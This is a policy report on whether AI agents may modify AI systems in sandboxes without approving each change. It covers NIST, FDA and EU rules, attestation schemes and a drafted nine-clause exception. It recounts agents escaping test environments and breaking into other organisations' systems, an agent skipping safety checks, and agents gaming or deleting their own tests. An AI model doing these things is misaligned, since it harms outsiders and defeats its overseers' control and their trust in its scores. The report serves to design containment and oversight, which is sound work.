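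In ITIL, a widely used body of guidance on running IT services, a "standard change" is a low-risk change that the organisation understands well, has documented and has authorised in advance. Replacing a failed disk is a typical example. Somebody writes the procedure, including how to undo the change, and a change manager or board assesses the risk. Staff can then follow the procedure whenever they need to, as long as they record each use. If it causes an incident, the organisation can withdraw the approval.

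The evidence for a standard change is usually a record of past successes, which is reliable when each change is nearly identical to the last. But fifty harmless edits to a prompt are a much weaker reason to expect the fifty-first to be harmless, because it may contain an instruction nobody has tried before.

Some of the maintenance agent's work would still qualify for advance approval. Restoring a saved prompt is much the same job each time, so the airline could pre-authorise it even in production, provided nobody else had edited the prompt in the meantime. A task such as "Improve how the agent handles cancellations" would not qualify, because it leaves open what the maintenance agent will write.

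In a sandbox, however, the airline could approve a different procedure: copy the customer-service agent, let the maintenance agent alter the copy for up to a week, save the results and delete the copy. Those steps stay the same whatever changes the maintenance agent makes, so the approver doesn't have to foresee the changes. The approver does need good evidence that the sandbox will contain them.

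### Test environments in the NIST catalogue

NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53, has more to offer on the environment. Since each organisation chooses which types of change need approval, an airline could leave out changes to test copies. Several other controls would then limit what the agent could do:

- CM-4(1) requires an organisation to analyse changes in a separate test environment before installing them in the live one, looking for flaws, incompatibility and deliberate malice. The separation must keep tests from affecting live operations and live information from slipping into the tests.
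- CM-5(5) limits who may change production systems and requires the organisation to review those rights periodically.
- AC-5 requires separation of duties, with access rights to match.
- SA-3(2) requires approval for using live data before production, and the test environment must then protect that data as strongly as its sensitivity demands.

Under these controls, the maintenance agent could have full rights in the test system and none in production, while an employee with production rights decides on releases. SA-3(2) would also cover a staging copy with real bookings.

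This is a workable basis for the exception, but the organisation has to write the exception itself. None of these four controls limits how many changes an agent may try or requires retesting the boundary when the agent gets a stronger model. They are also optional for most companies, and NIST's baselines include CM-4(1) only for high-impact systems. Nobody outside the airline has to agree that its rule is a good one, though an auditor can check whether the airline followed it.

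### The FDA's plan for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does require an outsider's agreement. A manufacturer that significantly changes a medical device normally has to submit it for review again, which is awkward for software that improves with new data. Under a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes its future changes in a submission for the device, and the regulator reviews the plan along with it. The current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends three parts:

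- The description of modifications lists the planned changes.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and install them.
- The impact assessment weighs their benefits and risks.

The manufacturer can then make each listed change without another submission. The guidance also explains when a modification still needs one, and includes a flowchart and example scenarios (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that FDA guidance creates no legally enforceable duties. But an authorised plan has legal force, because Congress provided in 2022 that changes consistent with such a plan need no further submission.

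*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), illustrates EU law with a program that estimates a patient's risk of death or major complications within 30 days of an operation. The example suits the American plan just as well. Suppose the manufacturer wants to retrain the program every year on more recent patients.

| Part of the plan | What the manufacturer might write |
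|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Retrain once a year on newer records, with the same inputs, purpose and kinds of patient |
| Modification protocol | Test each version on patients from hospitals that supplied no training data. Release it only if it detects at least as many complications overall, loses no more than one percentage point in any age group, and raises no more false alarms |
| Impact assessment | Estimates should keep up with changes in treatment, but could get worse for a small group. Separate results for each age group should reveal this |

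Suppose next year's version detects 84 per cent of the patients who go on to have complications, up from 81. If detection falls by no more than one percentage point in any age group and false alarms do not rise, the manufacturer can release it without asking the FDA again. But if detection among patients under 40 falls from 80 to 76 per cent, the new version fails, even though the average has improved. The manufacturer would also have to go back to the FDA to add a chest scan as an input, however good the results were, because the plan doesn't include that change.

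No regulator examines the retrained program before doctors start using it. This practice is the best legal precedent for the live reading of the exception, and it comes from a field in which mistakes can kill people. But the changes are narrow, and the FDA has seen the tests and the pass mark beforehand.

Even a good plan can leave out effects on other systems. In CERRE's example, the risk score feeds a program that advises on anaesthesia and another that monitors patients on the ward. The ward program uses a lower alarm threshold for patients with high risk scores. An update improves the score for elderly patients and stays within the plan, but the other two programs now receive scores unlike those their makers tested them on. The ward program may start to miss deteriorating patients even though nobody has changed it. Something similar could happen at the airline if a refund agent relied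 on notes written by the customer-service agent.

An agent that searches for its own improvements doesn't fit the first part of the plan. A manufacturer can promise to retrain on newer records, but the airline can't say in March what its agent will write in June. It could describe a class of edit, such as "up to fifty words in the cancellation instructions", but two edits of that length can have opposite effects. The modification protocol suits such an agent much better, because people can set tests and pass marks beforehand that apply to whatever the agent proposes. Lonkar's audit procedure uses the same idea and requires tens of thousands of test cases, which suggests how much more testing is needed when nobody can describe the change in advance.

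### Foreseen changes under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help control critical infrastructure. An agent that changes airline bookings is probably not one of them. But the Act's rules for high-risk systems show how a law can require human oversight without requiring a person to approve each action or change.

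Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it, but they don't generally have to approve each output. The Act requires such approval only for a small class of decisions based on remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

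Article 43 covers changes to the system. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider carries out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, gives the current definition. A change is a substantial modification if it is made after the system has gone on the market or into service, was not foreseen or planned in the initial assessment, and either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

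A provider can therefore avoid a new assessment by describing a change in the first one. For systems that keep learning in use, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, changes do not count as substantial if they were pre-determined and described in the technical documentation. The page carries a warning that a 2026 amendment has changed the article and that the displayed text is out of date. The European Commission's *Recital 128* describes such learning as a system automatically adapting how it carries out its functions. It is unclear whether this includes a system whose prompt another agent rewrites every week, but the general definition of a substantial change already excludes changes foreseen in the first assessment.

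For most of the listed high-risk uses, including hiring, the provider carries out this assessment without any outside body. The company is then approving its own changes in advance, which is a much weaker check than the FDA's review. CERRE points out that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment. A provider that wanted to let an agent edit its product freely would have an obvious reason to define it very broadly, although the changes must still stay within the limits set by the original risk assessment.

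CERRE's example of a retailer shows how hard it can be to tell a routine change from a substantial one. The retailer uses a high-risk system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. If it starts using the system to assess existing staff for promotion, adds their performance reviews and analyses videos, the change is probably substantial. If its staff just alter the scoring weights and lower the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's normal settings, the code and training data stay the same, but the risks may still change. CERRE suggests that future guidance should also consider system prompts that unlock new capabilities, weaker safeguards and changes to human oversight. On that view, dropping human approval could help to make a modification substantial.

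The classification matters because a company that substantially modifies somebody else's high-risk system becomes its provider, with all the provider's duties. If the retailer's maintenance agent could install edits in production, it might give the retailer those duties without any employee having decided to accept them. An edit to a test copy that never enters service should not have this effect, which is a practical reason to keep requiring a person to approve releases.

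Most of these rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the high-risk requirements, including Article 14. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Article 43 is in a different part of the Act, but there is little for a conformity assessment to check until those requirements apply. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

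### Whether the Act covers laboratory tests

Sandbox work may fall outside the AI Act. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on AI systems or models before they go on the market or into service, but not "testing in real world conditions". Article 2(6) also exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research.

It was already unclear which ordinary tests the exemption covered. Companies often try new versions on a random share of their users or give selected customers a private preview, and CERRE says it is uncertain whether this counts as real-world testing. High-risk systems have a regulated route for such trials, but general-purpose models and lower-risk systems seem to have none. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that the exceptions often do not fit the way AI researchers work. The airline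 would find it much harder to defend sending 1 per cent of real passengers to an untested prompt as exempt research than testing with invented passengers in a closed system.

The dispute became urgent after agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests. In late August, Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen confirmed that the AI Office had sent formal requests for information to several model providers, according to the Chinese legal commentary *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (Huxiu, 2026). In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both laboratories. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that they had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged these insufficient. The Office's questions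 covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring.

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays both sides of a legal argument reported by Euronews. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said the Act clearly does not apply to development and testing, and called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one that somebody has put into service. An unnamed Commission official agreed that the Commission would not enforce the rules in the testing phase, but said the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

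The comparison makes sense as policy, but the Act's wording doesn't easily support it. Breaking into another company's servers may no longer count as "testing", so the exemption might not protect it. But that isn't enough to bring it under the Act. The duties for general-purpose models apply to models on the EU market, which the Act defines as models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, and losing control of a model isn't supplying it. The exemption excludes real-world testing, but that doesn't obviously bring the break-in under the Act either, because the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of an AI system for its intended purpose.

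The Commission may have better arguments. The exemption covers testing "prior to" a model's release, so it may not protect tests on a model already on sale. Makers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce the risks those models pose. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that, according to people familiar with the matter, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

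It is also unclear whether the Act covers unreleased models. OpenAI reported that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face breach. Huxiu's commentary points to a gap in the Act, whose definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that companies use for research before putting them on the market. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that models may still fall under the Act even if nobody releases them. Recital 97 gives this view some support. Under that recital, a company's own model should be exempt from the duties when used in purely internal processes, but only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes most of the code for the next commercial model could well fall outside this exemption.

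On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. According to Stanciuc, the Commission responded that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales. It has not found that either company broke the law.

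Neither side of this dispute thinks a person must approve each change in a sandbox. If the official's view prevails, laboratories will be free to experiment as long as the sandbox holds, but will be responsible for what happens if it fails. If Scannell is right, the Act may not apply to them even if the sandbox fails, and victims will have to rely on other laws, such as those against computer crime.

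### Evidence instead of an approver

The schemes described so far rely on somebody knowing roughly what the change will be. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes approving the conditions for an action and leaving the agent free to decide how to reach it. The proposal is modelled on how institutions supervise doctors. A pharmacy dispenses a controlled drug without examining the doctor's reasoning, but the doctor needs a valid licence and the patient needs a record.

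Under this proposal, the agent has no power to carry out high-risk actions by itself. To release a program, for example, it goes through these steps:

1. It declares the action to a central program, the hub, which gives it a random identifier and a list of the evidence required.
2. It asks separate services to confirm each condition. One reports the test results, another the code reviews and a third the security scan. Each signs its answer together with the identifier and an expiry time.
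3. It hands the signed answers to the hub, which checks that they are genuine, current, complete and about this particular request.
4. The hub applies a fixed policy. It refuses by default, and otherwise carries out the release or gives the agent a narrow permission to do so.

The agent can't forge the evidence because it doesn't have the services' signing keys. It also can't reuse last week's test results, because they carry a different identifier. The hub records every decision in a log, where altering an old entry invalidates the later ones. A completed action produces a signed receipt, which the policy for another action can require.

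In Salfeld-Nebgen's example, the policy allows a release only if the tests passed and covered at least 80 per cent of the code, at least two reviewers approved it, no review comments remain open, and the scan found no critical or high-severity weaknesses. If the reviewers are people, the policy adds checks to human approval rather than replacing it. If they are programs, the release needs no human decision, and its safety depends on how good those programs are.

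The airline could use the same method to enforce Wang and Qi's two preconditions. The storage system would attest that it holds the old prompt, and a testing service would attest that the verifier's measured strength is above the minimum. Attestation could also control access to the sandbox. Before each session, separate services would repeat the engineer's checks on outside connections and stored passwords. If either check found a way out of the sandbox, or its last result had expired, the maintenance agent could not start. Controlling access this way suits an agent with unpredictable plans better than a standard change or the FDA's plan does, because the conditions apply to the environment rather than the edits.

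The hub can confirm who signed a statement but not whether it is true. Before Anthropic's hacking tests, for example, a validly signed statement that the environment had no internet access could still have been false. The services should therefore measure the condition directly rather than record what someone believes. A condition can also change between the check and the action, and a short expiry time reduces that risk but doesn't eliminate it.

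Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges other limits. An organisation still has to decide which actions are high-risk, and a badly written policy will allow bad actions even if it is followed exactly. An agent could also pursue a harmful goal through a series of properly attested steps, much as a doctor can write a valid prescription for an illegitimate purpose. Salfeld-Nebgen recommends human review for new or unusual patterns. Collecting several signatures would also be far too slow for each of the thousands of edits an agent might try overnight, so the method suits the start of a session or a release better than the work in between. Salfeld-Nebgen has published working software to demonstrate the idea but reports no trial of it in an organisation.

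## What a standard would have to say, and who could set it

Software can block an agent from starting if its sandbox fails a test, but somebody first has to write a standard that specifies the tests and what the agent may do once the sandbox passes them. Government bodies published several documents on agents in 2026, and much of their advice would fit into such a standard. The documents mostly leave open whether an agent in a sandbox still needs human approval.

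### What the Five Eyes agencies advise

The Australian Signals Directorate published its guide in May 2026 with partners from the other countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also say a person should first approve any high-impact action, such as resetting a system, sending data out of a network or deleting critical records.

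The people who design or operate the system should decide which actions need approval. An agent that decided this itself could skip a safeguard by misjudging the risk, much as Microsoft's agent shut down a virtual machine after only three of its five safety checks. The agencies suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. Approval by several agents is a weak check if they all run on the same model.

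Under this advice, the airline's maintenance agent could probably rewrite a copy of the prompt in a closed test system without asking anyone, because the edit affects no passenger and is easy to undo. It would need approval to connect the test system to the internet. So the guide roughly supports the sandbox reading of the exception, but only by implication. The agencies recommend sandboxes for testing agents before deployment and for restricting them in the early stages of use, but they don't expressly say that an agent working in one can act without approval.

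A cautious auditor could also read the guide the other way. The maintenance agent's task may not count as low-risk, even if each test is harmless, because the system it is changing will later deal with thousands of passengers. The agencies leave this judgement to the organisation, which should classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility.

An appendix lists what an organisation should have in place before it starts using agents. The organisation should limit each agent to the resources, operations and times it needs, and replace permanent passwords with credentials that expire when the job is done. It should run the infrastructure in a secure sandbox with limits on how fast an agent can make requests. It should also understand every component it installs and regularly test its incident response plans. The advice on credentials would probably have protected PocketOS, whose agent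 found a token that worked across the whole account. But the appendix doesn't include a way to prove that a sandbox is secure, which several companies have got wrong.

The Australian government has since set expectations for its own agencies. In June, the Digital Transformation Agency announced an addendum on agents to the government's technical standard for AI (DTA, 2026). Under the addendum, authorised staff should be able to watch an agent in real time, intervene, and pause or stop it. In the announcement, the agency doesn't mention an exception for test environments, but it recognises that different uses need different levels of control.

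It also describes agents as working "under the continuous supervision of authorised human personnel". This wording doesn't require anyone to approve each action, but taken literally, it would prevent an agency from leaving an agent to work alone overnight, which is one of the main benefits of the exception.

### American guidance for training and testing

In recent American documents, an "SI agent" is an ordinary AI agent. An executive order of 29 September replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order covers official documents and communications (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Presumably for this reason, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

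The centre's most relevant work is a set of ten practices that it wrote with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) covers incidents during the training and evaluation of agents. The agencies published it in October, after the summer's escapes from test environments. According to Johnson's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026), Google and Meta, as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, had reported escapes by then.

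The intended readers are organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks "with limited human supervision". The agencies therefore take unattended work for granted and recommend ways to contain it:

- An agent should reach the network only through a monitored gateway, and where possible only at addresses on a strict list.
- Each job should run on infrastructure that the organisation discards afterwards, where possible, and agents should communicate only through intended channels.
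- Engineers should find and restrict any way for an agent to leave something behind, copy a model's weights or run a model unmonitored.
- They should assume that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in the configuration.
- People and AI systems should both attack the controls before anyone relies on them, but AI systems should do so only where they couldn't harm critical systems.

OpenAI's agents used a shared package service to leave messages for one another and to get online, so the first three practices address things that have already happened. None of the ten practices requires people to approve an agent's actions. This is the closest any of these bodies comes to accepting the sandbox reading. But the advice is voluntary, and although it assumes unattended work, it doesn't give anyone permission for it, so a company whose own rules require approval would still have to change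 those rules.

The document also defines two terms that a standard could use. A control incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. It counts even if it affects nobody outside the organisation. A near-miss is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

If an attacker hides instructions in a web page and the agent obeys them, NIST, NSA and CISA do not treat the action as "uninstructed", so the attack is not the main cause of a control incident. The distinction makes sense for researchers who want to know whether a model misbehaved by itself. But if an organisation suspended the exception only after control incidents, the exception could stay in force while an attacker was directing the agent.

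NIST also has a broader programme on agents, the *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), which began in February and supports voluntary guidelines, shared protocols and research on how agents prove their identity. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued a series of posts on identity and authorisation. This work would help the airline, because a booking system can refuse the maintenance agent only if it can distinguish the agent from the employee whose account it uses. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May meeting of more than 400 people, with plans to update the general guidelines for responding to incidents. NIST's recent work is mainly about identifying agents and handling failures, and it has not produced an express exception for sandboxes.

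### Who could set the exception

Four kinds of body could write the rule, and they differ most in how much they can find out.

| Who sets the rule | What it can enforce | What it can verify |
|---|---|---|
| A company's change board | Access rights and the company's own procedures | Everything in the company's logs, though no outsider checks the board |
| A standards body | Nothing by itself | Nothing, unless auditors inspect companies against the standard |
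| A sector regulator | Fines and conditions on doing business in its industry | Records that it demands and sites that it inspects |
| A legislature | Duties on every company, with penalties and liability | Whatever a regulator with enough staff and access can discover |

A change board could act first. NIST's catalogue already lets each organisation choose which changes need approval, so the airline's board could exempt test copies at its next meeting. It could also enforce the rule by not giving the maintenance agent an account on the live system. But a board judges its own colleagues and may be under pressure to let them work faster. If it ignores its own rule, nobody outside the organisation will know until something goes wrong.

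A standards body can define a good boundary test once, so that each company doesn't have to invent its own. NIST's guidance is voluntary, but voluntary standards can still gain force. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) expects NIST's work on agents to influence what buyers require and what supervisors do, so it advises institutions to take part early. In the private sector, card companies require merchants by contract to follow the PCI DSS standard.

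Regulators can demand information that a standards body could only request. The FCA collected records of more than a million changes from financial firms, and the FDA already approves plans for future changes to medical devices. But regulators' coverage has gaps. An aviation authority may have little interest in an airline's chatbot, and no American regulator has general responsibility for AI laboratories.

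Congress could create a regulator to set the standard. By early December 2026, members had put forward three main proposals, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None is law, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Main difference | What it could mean for sandbox work |
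|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | The regulator could test models but could not hold a laboratory to a sandbox standard |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Government approval before release of an advanced model | An outsider would decide on release, after the sandbox work had ended |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties | Evaluators could check the boundary themselves, and the laboratory would pay if it failed |

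The SAFE AI Act would suit the exception best. Liability gives a laboratory a reason to build a good boundary without requiring anyone to approve the agent's individual actions, and on-site evaluators could find a weak boundary before it failed. However, most of the Act's measures would start only after 18 months, and the draft has just one Republican backer.

Who should set the rule depends mainly on who would suffer if the sandbox failed. If the airline's test system leaks or breaks, most of the damage falls on the airline and its customers. For the airline, a change board that follows a public standard is probably enough, since data protection and consumer law still apply. When laboratories' sandboxes failed, the victims included Hugging Face and the owners of 15 systems that installed a malicious package, none of whom had any say in the tests. A laboratory's board has less reason to prevent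 losses to strangers, so somebody outside the laboratory needs the power to inspect and penalise it.

Laboratories could instead promise to follow a common rule. In September, President Trump brought technology executives together to sign a voluntary framework for self-regulation (Leong, 2026, *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*). Such a promise has the same weakness as an internal board if nobody outside can check it. Johnson reports that many researchers at the leading companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. If they are right, companies can't reliably report their own failures, even if they want to.

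### A draft of the exception

The nine clauses below are this report's own, based on the evidence and guidance in this and earlier sections. No official body has proposed or endorsed them. An AI agent could change AI systems without a person approving each change as long as the organisation met all nine.

1. *Environment.* The agent works in a bounded environment. A written statement names the people and systems that the boundary protects. Tests from the past 30 days show that no program in the environment can reach production or the internet, except through connections on a short list. Only the owner can add to the list.
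2. *Changes.* The agent may alter copies of an AI system's weights, system prompt, tools, skills and surrounding code. It may not alter anything that limits, records or judges its own work, including its permissions, the boundary, the logs, the tests and the release procedure. It may not use real personal data without separate approval.
3. *Undoing and testing.* The organisation keeps a copy of everything the agent can alter, in a place the agent cannot reach, and has practised restoring it. Any score used to support a release comes from test cases the agent has never seen. With it goes the verifier's measured strength, or the word "unmeasured".
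4. *Records.* A log outside the agent's control holds every action, candidate change and score, including those of rejected candidates. A separate monitor watches the agent's actions as they happen and can block them.
5. *Owner.* One named employee answers for the environment and for what the agent does there. The owner checks the boundary tests before work begins. The owner or a named deputy can stop the agent within 15 minutes at any hour.
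6. *Release.* A person who did not set the agent's task decides whether each change enters production. That person sees the change, the test results, the number of candidates the agent tried and the way to undo it. A model that starts work on real resources inside the company has entered production. The organisation sometimes plants a faulty change to measure how many its reviewers catch.
7. *Expiry.* The permission lapses after 90 days, or sooner if the agent gets a new model or new tools, or if the environment changes. The owner can renew it after repeating the boundary tests.
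8. *Suspension.* Work stops at once if the agent reaches anything off the list, alters something it may not alter or obeys an outsider's hidden instructions, or if the log or monitor fails. It resumes only when the boundary has passed new tests and a senior manager who knows the cause agrees.
9. *Audit.* Each year, an outsider who did not help to build the environment tests the boundary and reads a sample of the logs. A laboratory whose models could attack other systems arranges this before each new model starts work. It reports every escape to the government and to the organisations affected.

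Existing guidance already contains much of this, but with gaps.

| Clause | A failure it answers | Australian Signals Directorate and partners | NIST, NSA and CISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Anthropic wrongly believed that its tests had no internet access | Recommend sandboxes, without a way to prove their limits | Supply most of it, without a date by which to retest |
| Changes | An agent that can edit its tests can pass anything | Forbid agents to change their own permissions, but don't mention tests | Limit access to what the task needs |
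| Undoing and testing | PocketOS kept its backups within the agent's reach | Recommend saved versions and rollback | Recommend clean recovery copies and validated monitors |
| Records | A reviewer sees only the luckiest of 60 candidates | Supply most of it, but not the record of rejected candidates | Recommend monitoring and keeping evidence |
| Owner | A contractor and a manager each know half of the risk | Assign responsibility, but not to one person | Recommend ways to stop an agent quickly |
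| Release | A laboratory uses a model internally that nobody released | Require approval of high-impact actions | Address incidents, not ordinary releases |
| Expiry | AISI kept relying on an old decision about internet access | Recommend expiring credentials and delegations | Recommend new checks after an incident |
| Suspension | OpenAI's agents broke through a service again after a rebuild | Restrict an agent automatically when it behaves unexpectedly | Supply most of it, but define incidents to leave out hijacked agents |
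| Audit | Anthropic's first search missed an incident | Recommend regular reviews by third parties | Recommend outside auditors and notice to government |

### Why the clauses take this form

The first clause requires a written statement of whom the boundary protects, because such a statement would have made the gap in AISI's sandbox easier to notice.

The draft doesn't require approval for deletions, although *Containing the Autonomous Operator* would, even in a development system. If the organisation has a good copy that the agent can't reach, undoing a deletion takes a few minutes. Without such a copy, the agent doesn't qualify for the exception.

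The draft sets no minimum verifier strength because a person still decides on release and mainly needs to know how far to trust the score. Wang and Qi need a minimum because their rule lets a change go live without a person approving it, but they could not say what it should be. If a verifier is marked "unmeasured", the reviewer should read some of the conversations before deciding.

The log has to include failed candidates, which companies may be tempted to throw away. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give an example of why an agent should have no power over its log. An insider asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, because its permissions allow it, and destroys the evidence. The agencies want a person to approve any request to delete logs.

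They also warn that an agent's logs can be long, repetitive and hard to interpret. In practice, an automated monitor will have to do most of the reading. Johnson reports that Chris Painter, president of the evaluation organisation METR, told Congress that leading companies already rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor models in tests. The October guidance warns against relying on AI monitors alone, so the draft also has an outsider read a sample of the logs.

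No experiment supports the exact figures of 30 days, 90 days and 15 minutes. Stopping an agent within 15 minutes would be faster than AISI's team managed but far too slow to have saved PocketOS's database, so a quick stop can't replace a sound boundary. The expiry date addresses risks that build up more slowly. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners imagine a purchasing agent whose permissions the organisation reviewed only at the start. Other agents gradually come to trust it, and an attacker who takes over one of its tools can then change contracts and approve payments.

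Not every near-miss should lead to suspension. A capable agent will sometimes request a blocked address by mistake, and people would soon ignore a rule that stopped all work each time. The monitor can record a blocked attempt for the owner to read the next morning. But if the agent gets through, work has to stop. Under the draft, a senior manager decides whether to restart, because one of OpenAI's teams had noticed unauthorised activity weeks before its leaders understood what it meant. Johnson reports a similar request in the federal guidance, that executives take a more personal part in pausing and restarting projects.

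It may be hard to find a suitable auditor. Johnson describes critics who think Anthropic and OpenAI depend too heavily on a few little-known non-profits and ask why they don't use established security firms. Security firms know how to test a network but may know less about how a model behaves under test, so a laboratory may well need both kinds of auditor. The company that built the environment should not audit it. An outsider could have tested Anthropic's open connection without knowing what the company or its supplier believed about it.

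Software could enforce perhaps half of the draft. A program like Salfeld-Nebgen's hub could block a session from starting if the boundary tests were more than 30 days old, the permission had lapsed or the monitor was not running. It could not check whether the owner understood the boundary or the reviewer had read the change. Those parts depend on people, and the draft's only test of how well people do their job is planting faulty changes.

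The arrangement may cost more than it saves. In the earlier calculation with invented numbers, the airline gained only £2,000 a year if release review did not improve, and an annual audit could easily cost more than that. That calculation left out the value of the agent's faster work, which may be the main reason to want the exception. A small company could rent a sandbox from a cloud provider, so that one audit of the provider's design served many customers. Each customer would still have to test its own passwords and connections, which is where PocketOS went wrong. If even that is too expensive, the company can keep approving changes one at a time.

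### The airline's prompt line

The airline's owner starts by testing the boundary. A request to an outside website fails, none of the stored passwords works on the live booking system, and a marked test record never appears in production. The only listed connection goes to the company that runs the model. The passengers are all invented, so no real person's details leave through it.

Overnight, without human approval, the maintenance agent writes 60 versions of the line about confirming cancellations and tries each on 100 simulated conversations. Some versions make the customer-service agent worse, and one stops it from cancelling anything, but these mistakes disappear when the copies are deleted.

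By morning, one version has the best score, and the reviewer needs to know how much of that is luck. Suppose the old prompt leads to a confirmation in half of the conversations. Even if none of the 60 versions had any effect, the best would still score about 12 percentage points above its true rate. The airline therefore tests the winner and the old prompt again, on 400 new conversations each. Each score will now typically be off by about 2.5 points, and is as likely to be too low as too high. If the new line gets 88 per cent and the old prompt 50, the improvement is real. If the scores are 53 and 50, luck could easily explain the difference, and the reviewer should probably reject the change.

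Since the final bookings mostly don't show whether the agent asked first, the airline could use a program that looks for the passenger's yes before each cancellation. Employees could then read a few hundred conversations to measure how often the program is right.

The draft permits all of this work. The work takes two human decisions instead of at least 60, one by the owner before the agent starts and one by a reviewer before release. The draft doesn't permit the agent to put the new line into production, however good the score is. If the airline wanted to use a staging copy with real bookings, someone would have to approve the use of that data first.

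### An agent that edits its own tests

Suppose the maintenance agent finds that one simulated passenger always causes its candidates to fail, and deletes that passenger from the test set. Every later candidate scores higher. No real passenger is affected, the airline can restore the test in seconds, and the agent has not left the sandbox.

The draft still forbids the deletion, because the agent has changed something used to judge its own work. The damage would come later, when a reviewer relied on the score. If the airline had followed the draft, the tests would be on a machine the agent could not alter, so the attempt would fail and the owner would read about it the next morning. If the deletion succeeded, that would mean the airline had set up the environment wrongly. Work would then stop until the airline fixed the permissions and scored the candidates again.

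A successful deletion would probably be a control incident under the NIST, NSA and CISA definition, even in a sealed test system, because the agent would have compromised a limit its operator had set. The deletion would be harder to classify if an employee had told the agent to "make the tests pass". That could be read as permission to change the tests, though the employee almost certainly meant the agent to change the prompt.

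The agent may have had a good reason, such as a simulated passenger who contradicts the airline's policy, so that no correct agent could pass. A rule that prevented the agent from pointing this out would waste useful information. Under the draft, the agent can write a proposed correction or a new test in a separate folder, and a person decides whether to adopt it. If they adopt it, earlier candidates need new scores, because results from two test sets aren't comparable.

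A laboratory may want an agent to improve its tests, for example by writing a harder one for its next model. The draft allows this if something other than the agent checks the test, such as a set of answers that experts have already ranked. Ganesan's Infinity Machine had no such check when it wrote its own scoring program and gave worse answers higher scores.

An agent can also exploit a faulty test without altering it, as Ganesan's agents did. The draft doesn't treat this as an escape, and the sandbox can stay open. But the score is worthless, so nobody should use it to support a release until someone repairs the test.

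### An overnight training run on a shared cluster

A laboratory wants an agent to train a small model between 7 p.m. and 8 a.m. The agent may use 64 processors on a cluster where the laboratory is also training its main model. If the agent's code crashes at 9 p.m., the agent can fix it and restart the training without waking anybody, which saves most of the night.

The work qualifies only if the cluster itself enforces the limit and keeps the agent away from the main run and its saved copies. Shared storage and network connections need their own limits, because heavy traffic could slow the main run even if the agent never touched it. If the laboratory can't separate the jobs this well, a person should approve the run and the agent's changes to it.

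These limits cap the computing time the laboratory can lose at 832 processor-hours (64 processors for 13 hours), or £1,664 if each processor-hour costs £2. The owner or a deputy has to be on call all night so that someone with the right to stop the agent is available to do it.

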